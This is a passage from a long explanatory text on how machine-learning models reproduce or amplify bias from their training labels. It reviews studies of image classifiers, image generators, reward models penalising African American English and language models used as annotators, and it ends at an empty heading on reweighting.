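In another test, they trained models on COCO pictures with the people either visible, partly obscured by noise or completely covered. The original score rose from 0.010 to 0.019 as more of each person was hidden, which would mean that hiding gender made the bias worse. In the directional scores, only activity-to-gender amplification rose, from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had little except the objects to guess the person's gender from. Gender-to-activity amplification fell from about zero to slightly below zero.

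Both measures give a model an amplification score of zero if it copies its labels exactly, a limitation that matters more when the labels are stereotyped. Wang and Russakovsky show this with COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, yet the tool's false positive rates differed greatly between two racial groups. The labels for such tools typically come from arrest records, which depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

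### Why models lean on group cues

Training usually rewards a model for correct answers, and a group cue can help it answer correctly when other evidence is weak. In the painting example, suppose that half of the photographs are too dark to show what the person is doing. If the model ignores gender, it will label half of these dark photographs correctly. If it guesses "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man, it will label 75% of them correctly.

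In the dark half, the model is most accurate if it always guesses the majority label for each gender, which is right 75% of the time. If it instead guessed "painting" for a random 75% of the women, it would be right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. With majority guessing, the model predicts painting for 87.5% of all women (75% in the clear half and 100% in the dark half) and 12.5% of all men. The gap between women and men therefore grows from 50 points in the labels to 75 points in the predictions.

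The same reasoning could explain the cooking result. If 33% of the cooks were men, and a model recognised the cook's gender in about half of the pictures and guessed "woman" in the rest, it would label only about 16% of the cooks as men. Nobody has shown that the 2017 model worked this way, but it was short of good evidence, since it identified the activity and correctly filled a role in it only about 24% of the time.

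This kind of amplification arises when a system converts probabilities into definite labels. A model that gave each woman in a dark photograph a 75% probability of painting would not, on average, widen the gap.

### Model size, training time and skew

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested these ideas under controlled conditions in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They took standard collections of small pictures and sorted the objects at random into a positive and a negative class. They then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. The more unevenly they split the inverted pictures between the classes, the stronger a clue the group gave to the class. A separate model could detect the inversion 96% of the time in one collection and 100% in another, so the group was very easy to recognise.

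There was no amplification when group and class were unrelated. Amplification generally increased as the skew grew stronger, then disappeared when the group fully determined the class, leaving nothing to amplify. In the collection with the harder pictures, it peaked at a weaker skew and became slightly negative at the maximum skew, probably because the model sometimes misjudged the group.

Amplification first fell and then rose as model size increased. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on the group because they cannot detect much else, whereas large models can detect both group and class and use the group to become more confident. Accuracy kept improving with size, so the most accurate model was not the one that amplified least.

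Amplification was strongest early in training. The models quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the skew and improved much more slowly on those that did not. As training continued, they relied more on the objects themselves and amplification declined, though it rose slightly again near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that models predicted the inversion and the object defined the group, the models reduced the skew early in training.

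In a final experiment, researchers overlaid two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. Models reduced the skew when the group picture was faint, and increasingly amplified it once the group picture was more visible than the class picture. The result suggests that amplification depends mainly on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class the model should predict.

If Hall and colleagues' finding also holds for text, hate-speech classifiers are at particular risk of amplifying bias, because a dialect or the name of a group is easier to detect than hateful intent. This may partly explain why they wrongly flagged so many harmless tweets in African American English. This is an extrapolation, because the study only tested models that sorted images into two classes. Its labels were also all correct, so it measured how models amplify skew in the data, not errors by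 annotators.

### When the comparison is unfair

Image generators can seem to amplify stereotypes far more than they do if researchers compare the wrong things. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures and captions in the web collection LAION. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared the share of women in those pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation.

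Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. But many training captions mention gender, and the prompts did not. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Among training pictures whose captions had no gender words, women also made up 10% of the engineers.

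The table shows how far the generated pictures moved away from an even split between men and women, compared with different sets of training pictures.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
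| Captions that also served as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the problem, because a prompt that mentions a woman largely determines the gender of the person the model draws. With identical captions and prompts that contained no gender words, the average was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. After both corrections in the fourth row, "A photo of the face of" an engineer or other worker still produced 1.11 points of amplification, while "A portrait photo of" one produced 8.72.

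Seshadri and colleagues show that the model mostly reproduced its training data, but people who type a short prompt still get pictures that are more stereotyped than the training collection as a whole.

The finding about mechanics also makes it hard to separate who appears in the pictures from how people label them. The collection contained more female engineers than the model's output suggested, but caption writers often specified that they were female, so "engineer" alone mostly referred to men. Similarly, the Flickr30K captions mentioned the ethnicity of Black babies more often than that of white babies. Even if each caption is accurate, a model can learn from the captions together that an engineer is a man unless the prompt specifies otherwise. The study did not test this by rewriting the captions and retraining the model.

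### How much the data predict

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* makes a similar comparison for thousands of words at once. The researchers used software to find people in a collection of roughly 400 million pictures, and labelled the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of about 200 million of those people. Pictures whose captions contained crime-related words included 51% more people labelled Black and 206% more people labelled Middle Eastern than expected, and 22% fewer people labelled white.

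For each of 2,261 words, such as "sailor" and "client", the researchers took the pictures that showed only men or only women and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured the gender association of the same words in models trained on this collection or similar ones. For the picture-matching model CLIP, they compared how closely each word matched pictures of women and of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women.

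A linear prediction from the training data explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images, and 64% and 63% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias explained. They could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

These percentages describe how well the training data predict differences between words, not how much a model amplifies them. If a model doubled the skew for every word, the data would still predict its associations perfectly. The remaining 30–40% does not have to come from the model either, since indirect associations between words could also contribute.

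The gender and race labels came from classifiers. The researchers trained these on a sample of people labelled by three language models that can read images, using only the cases in which the three models agreed. In a check on 648 pictures, two human annotators never labelled someone "male" whom the classifier had labelled "female", or the reverse. Agreement on race was only moderate, but the classifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.65). One of the three language models also labelled the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it mislabelled the same kinds of people both times, its errors would make the data and the generator look more alike than they are.

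The study also measured existing models rather than training new ones on altered data. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, argues that developers still cannot predict which changes to a dataset would produce a given level of bias. That may be slightly too pessimistic about amplification, since *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives conditions under which models should strengthen or weaken a bias and reports that its predictions match experiments.

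### Changing only the labels

Several recent studies isolate the effect of labels by training models on the same items with different labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) applies this idea to individual decisions by changing selected training labels, retraining the model and checking whether its prediction for a particular person changes.

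Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used seven datasets on topics such as income, employment and disease. They changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, for instance by marking women with a visible lung problem as healthy. They changed labels only in the data used to develop the models, then tested the models on the original labels. The table shows the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases that the model found. The last column shows how well another model could identify a person's group from the remaining data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

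| Dataset and groups | Original labels | 20% changed | All changed | How identifiable the group was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.935 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.682 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.694 |

The models learned the false pattern when they could tell the groups apart. Otherwise, wrong labels for one group tended to reduce detection in both, so the gap between them grew little or not at all. The researchers confirmed this by removing the features that best revealed the group, which weakened the effect of the altered labels.

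The eight-point increase for the X-rays is close to reproduction, although it looks like attenuation when compared directly with the 20% of women's cases that the labels missed. The models probably found only about half of the men's cases, and losing a fifth of that detection rate would create a gap of about ten points.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared the effects of wrong labels and of missing people. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed most gaps. In the income data, removing all women produced the same gap (0.21) as changing 20% of the high-earning women's labels. This comparison concerns the size of a group, so it does not cover the kind of skew in the cooking pictures, where women were plentiful but concentrated in certain activities.

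A study of university admissions gives a more exact measure of how much bias a model passes on. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, each with a score from 4 to 20. They added an average of b points to the men's scores and subtracted the same amount from the women's, then trained a model to predict the altered scores from the application documents. To test the model, they changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predictions for the male and female versions. Their theory predicts a difference of:

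difference = difference with the original labels + 2b × 0.91

The figure 0.91 measures how strongly these changes affected whether an application looked male to the model. If the altered scores favoured men by two points (b = 1), the model should reproduce about 1.8 points of that gap, slightly reducing it. The measured differences roughly matched the formula.

The consequences were still severe when the predictions were used to make decisions. With the largest alteration (b = 2.5), admitting the top 20% of applicants by predicted score would have admitted almost no women. The model had no field for gender, but the wording of the documents revealed it almost perfectly. When Isley and colleagues instead gave the model 396 specific measures of merit, which revealed much less about gender, the difference almost vanished, even though the labels were just as biased.

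Biased labels may also lead a model to give more weight to group membership. In their 2026 work on image segmentation, in which a model outlines an object, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines of women's faces and left the photographs and the men's outlines unchanged. They report that this kind of label bias made the groups easier to distinguish in the model's internal representation of the images.

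The alterations in these experiments were artificial and much more uniform than real stereotypes. An earlier study, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), used naturally occurring errors, although software had made them. Each breast scan had two outlines of the tumour, one by an expert and one by software, and the software's outlines were less accurate for younger patients. Models trained on the experts' outlines also did worse for younger patients, with a gap of 0.040 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline. Models trained on the software's outlines had a 66% wider gap, of 0.066.

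The researchers call this amplification, but they compared two models, and amplification means a larger gap in a model's predictions than in the labels. Their other figures are mixed on whether that happened. The share of patients with a good outline was 8.9 percentage points lower for younger patients than for older ones in the software's labels and 11.5 points lower in the trained model's predictions, which suggests amplification. But younger patients got good outlines 70% as often as older ones in the labels and 79% as often in the predictions, which suggests the model reduced the gap.

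The choice of test labels mattered too. When the researchers judged the expert-trained model against the software's outlines, its gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040. Changing only some of the training labels had less predictable effects. The researchers replaced the experts' outlines with the software's only where the software had done well. The gap was 0.042 when they did this for younger patients and 0.057 for older ones. They consider neither effect meaningful, but the second is hard to dismiss without testing the difference directly.

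## Preference labels and language models as annotators

Hate-speech annotators label one post at a time, while people who help train chatbots usually read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Stereotypes can affect these preference labels too. Language models now assign many labels of both kinds, so one model's biases may enter the training data of the next.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

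Developers first train a language model to predict text from the web and other sources, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably give helpful or safe answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt and raters mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

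Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for turning choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(raters prefer A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose raters compare answers that say the same thing, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English (AAE). If 40% of the raters always reject the AAE answer and the others choose at random, the standard answer wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits only if the standard answer's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

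Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. Its strength, β, determines how far the difference in scores affects what the model writes. If training works perfectly,

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in scores / β)

If a model at first wrote both versions equally often, it would end up writing the standard one 70% of the time with a β of 1, 84% with a β of 0.5 and 97% with a β of 0.25. A minority of raters could therefore remove almost all of the dialect from the model's answers.

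In practice, raters rarely compare two answers that differ only in dialect. The reward model learns from pairs that differ in many ways, and it may learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports an 89.5% preference for structured answers among reward models and language models used as judges, and suggests that training amplifies small stylistic skews in preference data. Something similar could happen with dialect, though the experiments did not test it.

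Raters can also reject strong dialect features for reasons other than prejudice. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English, compared two styles of chatbot answer in their own dialect. They preferred the style designed for assistant replies in 81% of comparisons and the style designed for user messages in 4%. Their comments suggest that they found strong dialect features natural in a user's message but out of place in an assistant's reply.

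### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on AAE, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers according to rules for AAE grammar and pronunciation. On average, the models scored the better answer higher in about 78% of the original pairs and 74% of the rewritten ones. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models.

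One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred a refusal in the original version but the answer "1234" in the AAE version. This result is hard to interpret because the rewriting software had filled the refusal with spellings such as "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" contained nothing to rewrite. The model may have penalised the odd spelling rather than misinterpreted the dialect. AAE-speaking students had given similar rewritten texts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a dialect classifier still rated the rewritten answers as closer to white speakers' English than to AAE.

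All 17 models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 real AAE texts with standard versions written by people, nine models significantly preferred the AAE texts, six significantly preferred the standard ones, and two showed no significant preference. The AAE texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models do not normally score. Neither test combined natural AAE with a realistic task.

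Training depends on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model ranked the standard English answer above the one rewritten in AAE. Some users might agree with that ranking, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy, if it is real, is harder to excuse, because people who write in AAE still want the better answer.

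In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found a much less consistent pattern after giving ten reward models reasoning problems in each dialect, followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the direction of the difference varied by subject. On average, they favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and AAE for logic and planning. All the effects were small (at most 0.25 standard deviations). Such gaps should matter little for training, because a penalty that applies equally to every answer to a question doesn't change which answer scores highest.

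Neither study tested whether raters dislike AAE, and both offer other explanations for a low score. Mire and colleagues estimate that AAE is rare in the public preference datasets they could examine, so the reward models had little of it to learn from, whatever the raters thought. Elle found that nine pretrained models, not yet trained on preference labels, were worse at predicting AAE than standard text with the same meaning. Reward models usually start from pretrained models like these. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would have to train reward models on the same answers with choices from different raters. They would also need information about the raters, which developers seldom publish.

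### Gender and race in reward scores

Reward models can also favour stereotypes in standard English. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used the StereoSet test, which offers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of a text. For example, after a sentence about an Arab man, one continuation calls him a pacifist and another says he is probably a terrorist.

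Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred stereotypes about gender and 12 preferred stereotypes about occupations. None significantly preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven models preferred the stereotypes and seven preferred the opposite. An overall score can hide such differences: Skywork-8B, a popular model, looked almost neutral overall because it chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender but only 43% of pairs about race.

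Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and occupation. They didn't examine the preference data, and their results from a second test weaken the inference. The test used pairs of sentences about workers that differed only in their pronouns. Six reward models tended to score the male version higher, four the female version, and six had no clear preference. If raters had consistently taught the models to favour one gender, the models should have favoured the same one.

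Avoiding a stereotype on this test does not always reflect good judgment either. InternLM2-7B avoided racial stereotypes most strongly of the five models the researchers studied closely, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. That tendency disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so it may partly reflect the format of the test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not use the scores to train a language model, so their effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

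### Before and after feedback training

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model trained with human feedback to an earlier one trained without it. The researchers adapted the "matched guise" method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 versions of five language models a tweet in African American English (AAE) or standard English, with a prompt such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and measured how likely each model was to continue with particular adjectives. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations, and unmatched tweets in both dialects.

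The adjectives came from surveys, starting in 1933, that asked Americans which traits were typical of various ethnic groups. For three of the five language models, the adjectives most strongly linked with African American English (AAE) included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". Across all the models, the associations with AAE were closest to the 1933 survey answers about African Americans. The models gave much more positive adjectives when the prompt mentioned African Americans directly. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with dialect "covert" and those with the group's name "overt". Further tests with Appalachian English and misspelled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the covert associations.

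Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical court cases. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statement was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% of cases with standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' covert stereotypes as more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. But the survey participants responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to its dialect. People who read the same tweets might have been just as negative.

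The researchers then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. Favourability runs from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). A strength above zero means the model makes the stereotyped association.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability of overt associations | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of covert associations | −1.15 | −1.03 |
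| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. Feedback training seems to have taught the model to speak well of African Americans when a prompt mentions them, without much changing its associations with their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the small rise in the last row could easily be due to chance. The comparison involves only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

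These results point to pretraining as the main source of the dialect prejudice, because GPT-3 had it before raters' choices could have influenced the model. Preference labels apparently did not remove it. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Nineteen models as annotators

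A model with such associations may pass them into a dataset it annotates. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran experiments with names and dialect that tested 19 models from nine organisations as annotators. The models produced more than four million answers. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

In the names experiment, the texts contained almost no relevant information. One introduced a person by name and continued, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models had to judge whether the person was more likely than not to be intelligent, hireable, a drug user and so on, for 39 descriptions in all. Like an annotator who calls a smiling stranger "trustworthy", they had no evidence for an answer, and they had no "cannot tell" option. An annotator is likely to fall back on stereotypes in these conditions, yet most of the differences in the models'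 answers between names were slight.

The most consistent penalty was for self-discipline. Models answered "yes" 6.0 points less often for Black names than for White ones, and 2.6 to 3.1 points less often for Arab, Hispanic and Asian names. Some results contradicted familiar stereotypes. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with White names.

The models' preference for Black and Arab names when judging hireability was also unexpected, since real employers have called back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. This explanation fits the contrast between overt and covert stereotypes in GPT-3.5, but he did not test any model before and after such training. The evidence is stronger for Arab names, because 12 models individually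 showed a significant preference for them, while none did for Black names. Hispanic names had no consistent effect.

A name may suggest more than ethnicity. Törnberg chose 40 first names for each group, using voter records and another AI model's measure of how distinctive each name was. The Black names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the Arab names include Rajesh, which is usually Indian. Some of the small gaps could be due to these name choices.

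The dialect experiment used far fewer texts, with 15 pairs of personal introductions and 20 pairs of messages expressing frustration or confrontation. The models gave about 144,000 answers, but repeated answers about the same texts don't show how the models would treat other texts. Törnberg therefore averaged the answers for each text before testing the differences. The tests can establish a gap for these texts, but provide little evidence about other subjects or milder forms of the dialect.

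He created the AAE versions by applying nine features, such as "ain't" and double negatives, wherever the grammar allowed. An AAE speaker might use fewer of them in an introduction. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more AAE features, so the 77-point gap in "professional tone" may overstate the effect on ordinary writing.

The yes-or-no format can also exaggerate a difference. A model that assigns a 55% probability to a text being professional answers "yes", and at 45% it answers "no", so a small change in probability can reverse the label. The gap in "professional tone" ranged from 14.5 points in one model to 98.8 in another. Llama 4 Maverick labeled 94% of the standard texts professional and none of the AAE ones.

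### Reporting a convention or endorsing it

Törnberg asked the models whether each description was true of the person but did not specify whose standards to apply. If a model labels African American English (AAE) unprofessional, the label may therefore be an accurate description of employers' prejudice rather than a sign of bias in the model.

Other labels from the same experiment help distinguish the two possibilities. If the model's ratings reflected only conventions of style, AAE should get lower ratings for style but not for the writer's abilities.

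| Description | Change in "yes" answers for AAE (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 |
| Poor | +7.8 | 16 |
| Attended university | −6.1 | 14 |

The gaps are much smaller for descriptions of the person than for descriptions of how they write. The models were far less likely to call a writer of AAE an "educated speaker", but only slightly less likely to say that the person had attended university. Much of the 77-point gap therefore probably reflects conventions for describing language.

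However, style conventions do not explain the whole pattern, because they give no reason to treat a dialect as evidence of low intelligence or poor self-discipline. The results for poverty and university are more ambiguous, because a model could be drawing on real differences in income and education between groups. Llama 4 Maverick also linked 22% of the AAE introductions with prison but none of the standard ones, although the content was the same.

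A label that accurately records a convention can still do harm. A label for what employers consider professional may be useful to a researcher studying employers' prejudices, but a company that ranks applicants by it enforces the convention. The company could avoid this by asking whether the writer is clear and polite instead of whether a typical employer would approve.

### Models compared with people

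Törnberg did not give the texts to human annotators, so his results cannot show whether replacing people with models makes labels more or less biased. People may judge AAE harshly too. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE rather than standard English. Sabadin and colleagues also note that human annotators became less likely to call AAE tweets offensive when told which dialect the tweets were in. Researchers could repeat that test with language models by stating the dialect in the prompt.

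Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, used the 571 human-rated posts from Sap and colleagues' second study of annotators' attitudes. They asked two small language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, to label every post as toxic or not, and repeated the task 1,000 times with each model.

When Fröhling and colleagues combined up to 100 of a model's runs by majority vote, agreement with the human majority slowly fell as runs were added, then levelled off. Repeated runs of one model are much more like one person answering many times than like many different people, so voting does not remove the errors they share. The test measured only overall agreement, not whether the models labelled AAE more harshly than people did.

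Using several models may not help much either. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated the AAE texts lower for professional tone, so a majority vote among them would have kept the penalty.

### Personas in place of annotators

Some researchers try to obtain more varied labels by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Fröhling and colleagues sampled 1,000 such personas from a large collection that language models had written, mostly in response to web pages. The descriptions are short, such as a retired woman in Auckland who likes Sunday barbecues, and one is of a Brazilian spider rather than a person.

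The labels varied much more with personas than without them. Each persona gave similar results when the researchers ran it again, so the added variation was not just noise. But it may not resemble how real people differ. Many personas are defined by a job or hobby, and there is little reason to expect a biomedical engineer and a project manager to disagree about what is toxic.

Fröhling and colleagues tested identities that might matter more by inserting the word "black" or "conservative" into neutral personas, such as a political science professor writing a first book about democracy. The models then rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5.

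| Posts and model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| AAE posts, Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| AAE posts, Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black posts, Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black posts, Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Three of the four small gaps run in the same direction as those for Sap and colleagues' conservative annotators, who were harsher on AAE and more lenient on anti-Black posts. In the fourth, Mistral rated attacks on Black people as slightly less toxic with Black personas than with conservative ones. Inserting the persona word changed the average ratings so little that a company relying on such personas might gain hardly any diversity.

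The differences were much larger for a few posts. Qwen rated a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed form of the n-word 2.31 points less toxic when given Black personas than when given conservative ones. Fröhling and colleagues think this suggests that the word "black" led the model to take the friendly use into account.

That awareness is useful, but a persona can also replace a group's range of opinions with one supposedly typical view. Chance and colleagues' Black annotators hardly agreed with one another about posts containing the n-word. A model that always labels such posts acceptable when it imitates a Black annotator would leave out those who object. Because demographics predict an individual's labels only weakly, a model that makes group differences obvious would be stereotyping the annotators themselves.

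The persona experiment doesn't show how serious this problem is, because Fröhling and colleagues did not compare the spread of ratings among Black personas with the spread among Black people. They also used two small models from before 2025, and larger ones may imitate people better or exaggerate their differences more.

### Labels passed from model to model

Developers already train models on labels that other models produced. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of human raters. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that contains ratings by GPT-4, was among the training data for at least six of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested.

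Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4's strongest associations with African American English (AAE) were all negative. GPT-4's ratings helped train several of these reward models, but they may not have passed on this dialect prejudice, because GPT-4 was judging the quality of answers rather than the character of the people who wrote them, and few of the texts were in AAE.

Törnberg warns that models used as annotators can embed social biases in the datasets they label. His experiments show that the labels change with names and dialect, but he did not train a model on those labels. The evidence that a later model would learn the bias comes from other studies. When Ceccon and colleagues altered the labels of one group, models learned the false pattern if they could tell the groups apart. Language models can probably tell dialects apart, since Elle could identify dialect at least 99% of the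 time from the internal states of nine of them.

The size of an inherited bias is much less certain. In Isley and colleagues' admissions study, a model trained on biased scores should have reproduced about 91% of the added gap. At that rate, the nine-point gap in toxicity labels for AAE would shrink to 6.8 points after three generations of models, but it would grow to 30 points if each generation widened it by half. Both figures assume that each model learns only from the labels of the one before. In practice, developers combine labels from many sources and start from pretrained models that already have associations with dialect, so they could easily mistake a bias already in the pretrained model for one inherited from another model's labels.

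An experiment could separate the two by having a language model label a set of AAE texts twice, first in their original form and then in standard English versions. Researchers would then train two otherwise identical models on the original AAE texts, one with each set of labels. If the model trained on the first set penalized AAE more, the difference would have come from the labels.

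## Detecting and correcting stereotyped labels

Developers normally test a classifier on labels from the same annotators, following the same guidelines, as the training labels. If the annotators relied on a stereotype, a classifier that has learned the stereotype will score better than one that has not.

### A perfect score for a biased model

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups. Annotators wrongly flag 40% of the posts from group A and 10% of those from group B.

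| Model | Score on group A | Score on group B | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoids half of the annotators' mistakes | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Is right about every post | 60% | 90% | 75% |

The model that classifies every post correctly gets the lowest score because its outputs differ from 500 labels. Breaking the results down by group makes it look even worse, because it appears 30 points less accurate for group A than for group B. The model that copies the labels has a measured false positive rate of zero for both groups, since every post it flags is labeled "hateful".

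Further calculation on the same labels cannot expose the problem. The 400 flags among the 1,000 posts in group A could mean that none of the posts are hateful and annotators wrongly flag 40% of them. They could also mean that 400 posts are hateful and annotators make no mistakes, or that 250 are hateful and annotators flag all of those plus a fifth of the other 750. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate but would not show which explanation is correct.

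### Evidence from outside the dataset

Matched items are often the cheapest source of new evidence. Suppose a developer writes 200 posts in both African American English (AAE) and standard English, and shows each annotator only one version of any post so that nobody notices the comparison. The annotators flag both versions of 60 posts, neither version of 104, only the AAE version of 30 and only the standard version of 6. If dialect made no difference, the 36 posts with only one version flagged would split about evenly, because careless mistakes are equally likely in either version. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would then happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

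Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a language model's labels with a small sample of human labels, is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. The human annotators may share the bias, and a small sample may contain few texts with the relevant cue. The results also depend on which cue is tested, since his 19 models favoured Black and Arab names when judging hireability but penalised AAE.

A matched test shows that labels depend on the cue, but not which of two conflicting labels is right. To find out, a developer can ask better-informed people to relabel a sample. For example, AAE speakers could relabel 100 flagged posts and 100 cleared ones, chosen at random from those written in the dialect. The sample includes cleared posts because checking only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not hateful posts that the annotators missed. Telling the original annotators which dialect they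 are reading also changes their answers, though some of the change may come from annotators giving the answers they think the researcher wants.

Some labels can come from a better source than any annotator. People can report their own pronouns or pain, and a later event can show whether a prediction was correct. These sources can be skewed too, as arrest records and medical costs are, so a developer has to check whether the new measure carries the same bias as the old one.

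### X-rays and reported pain

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2021 study of knee pain as an example of using machine learning to remedy a health disparity. Black patients reported much more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists had given their X-rays the same severity grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may have made their pain worse. The grading scale, which doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations, may also have missed some of the damage.

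The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images from 2,877 people to predict each patient's own pain score from the image alone, then tested it on another 1,295 people. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for 43%.

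Even within each racial group, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did. This suggests that it used features of the knee related to pain, and was not just detecting a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients.

Changing the label helped even when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, though including them helped more. Without Black patients, the network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. With diverse training sets of the same size, the figure averaged 4.9 times.

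More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and both measures predicted individual pain poorly. The network's score explained 16% of the variation and the radiologists' grade 10%. The study does not show that radiologists stereotyped anybody, since they may have applied an inadequate scale correctly. The choice of label could still matter for treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive knee replacements. In a simulation that selected patients with severe pain and severe damage, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22% when the network's score replaced the grade. Whether those patients would benefit from surgery is unknown.

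### Reweighting the examples

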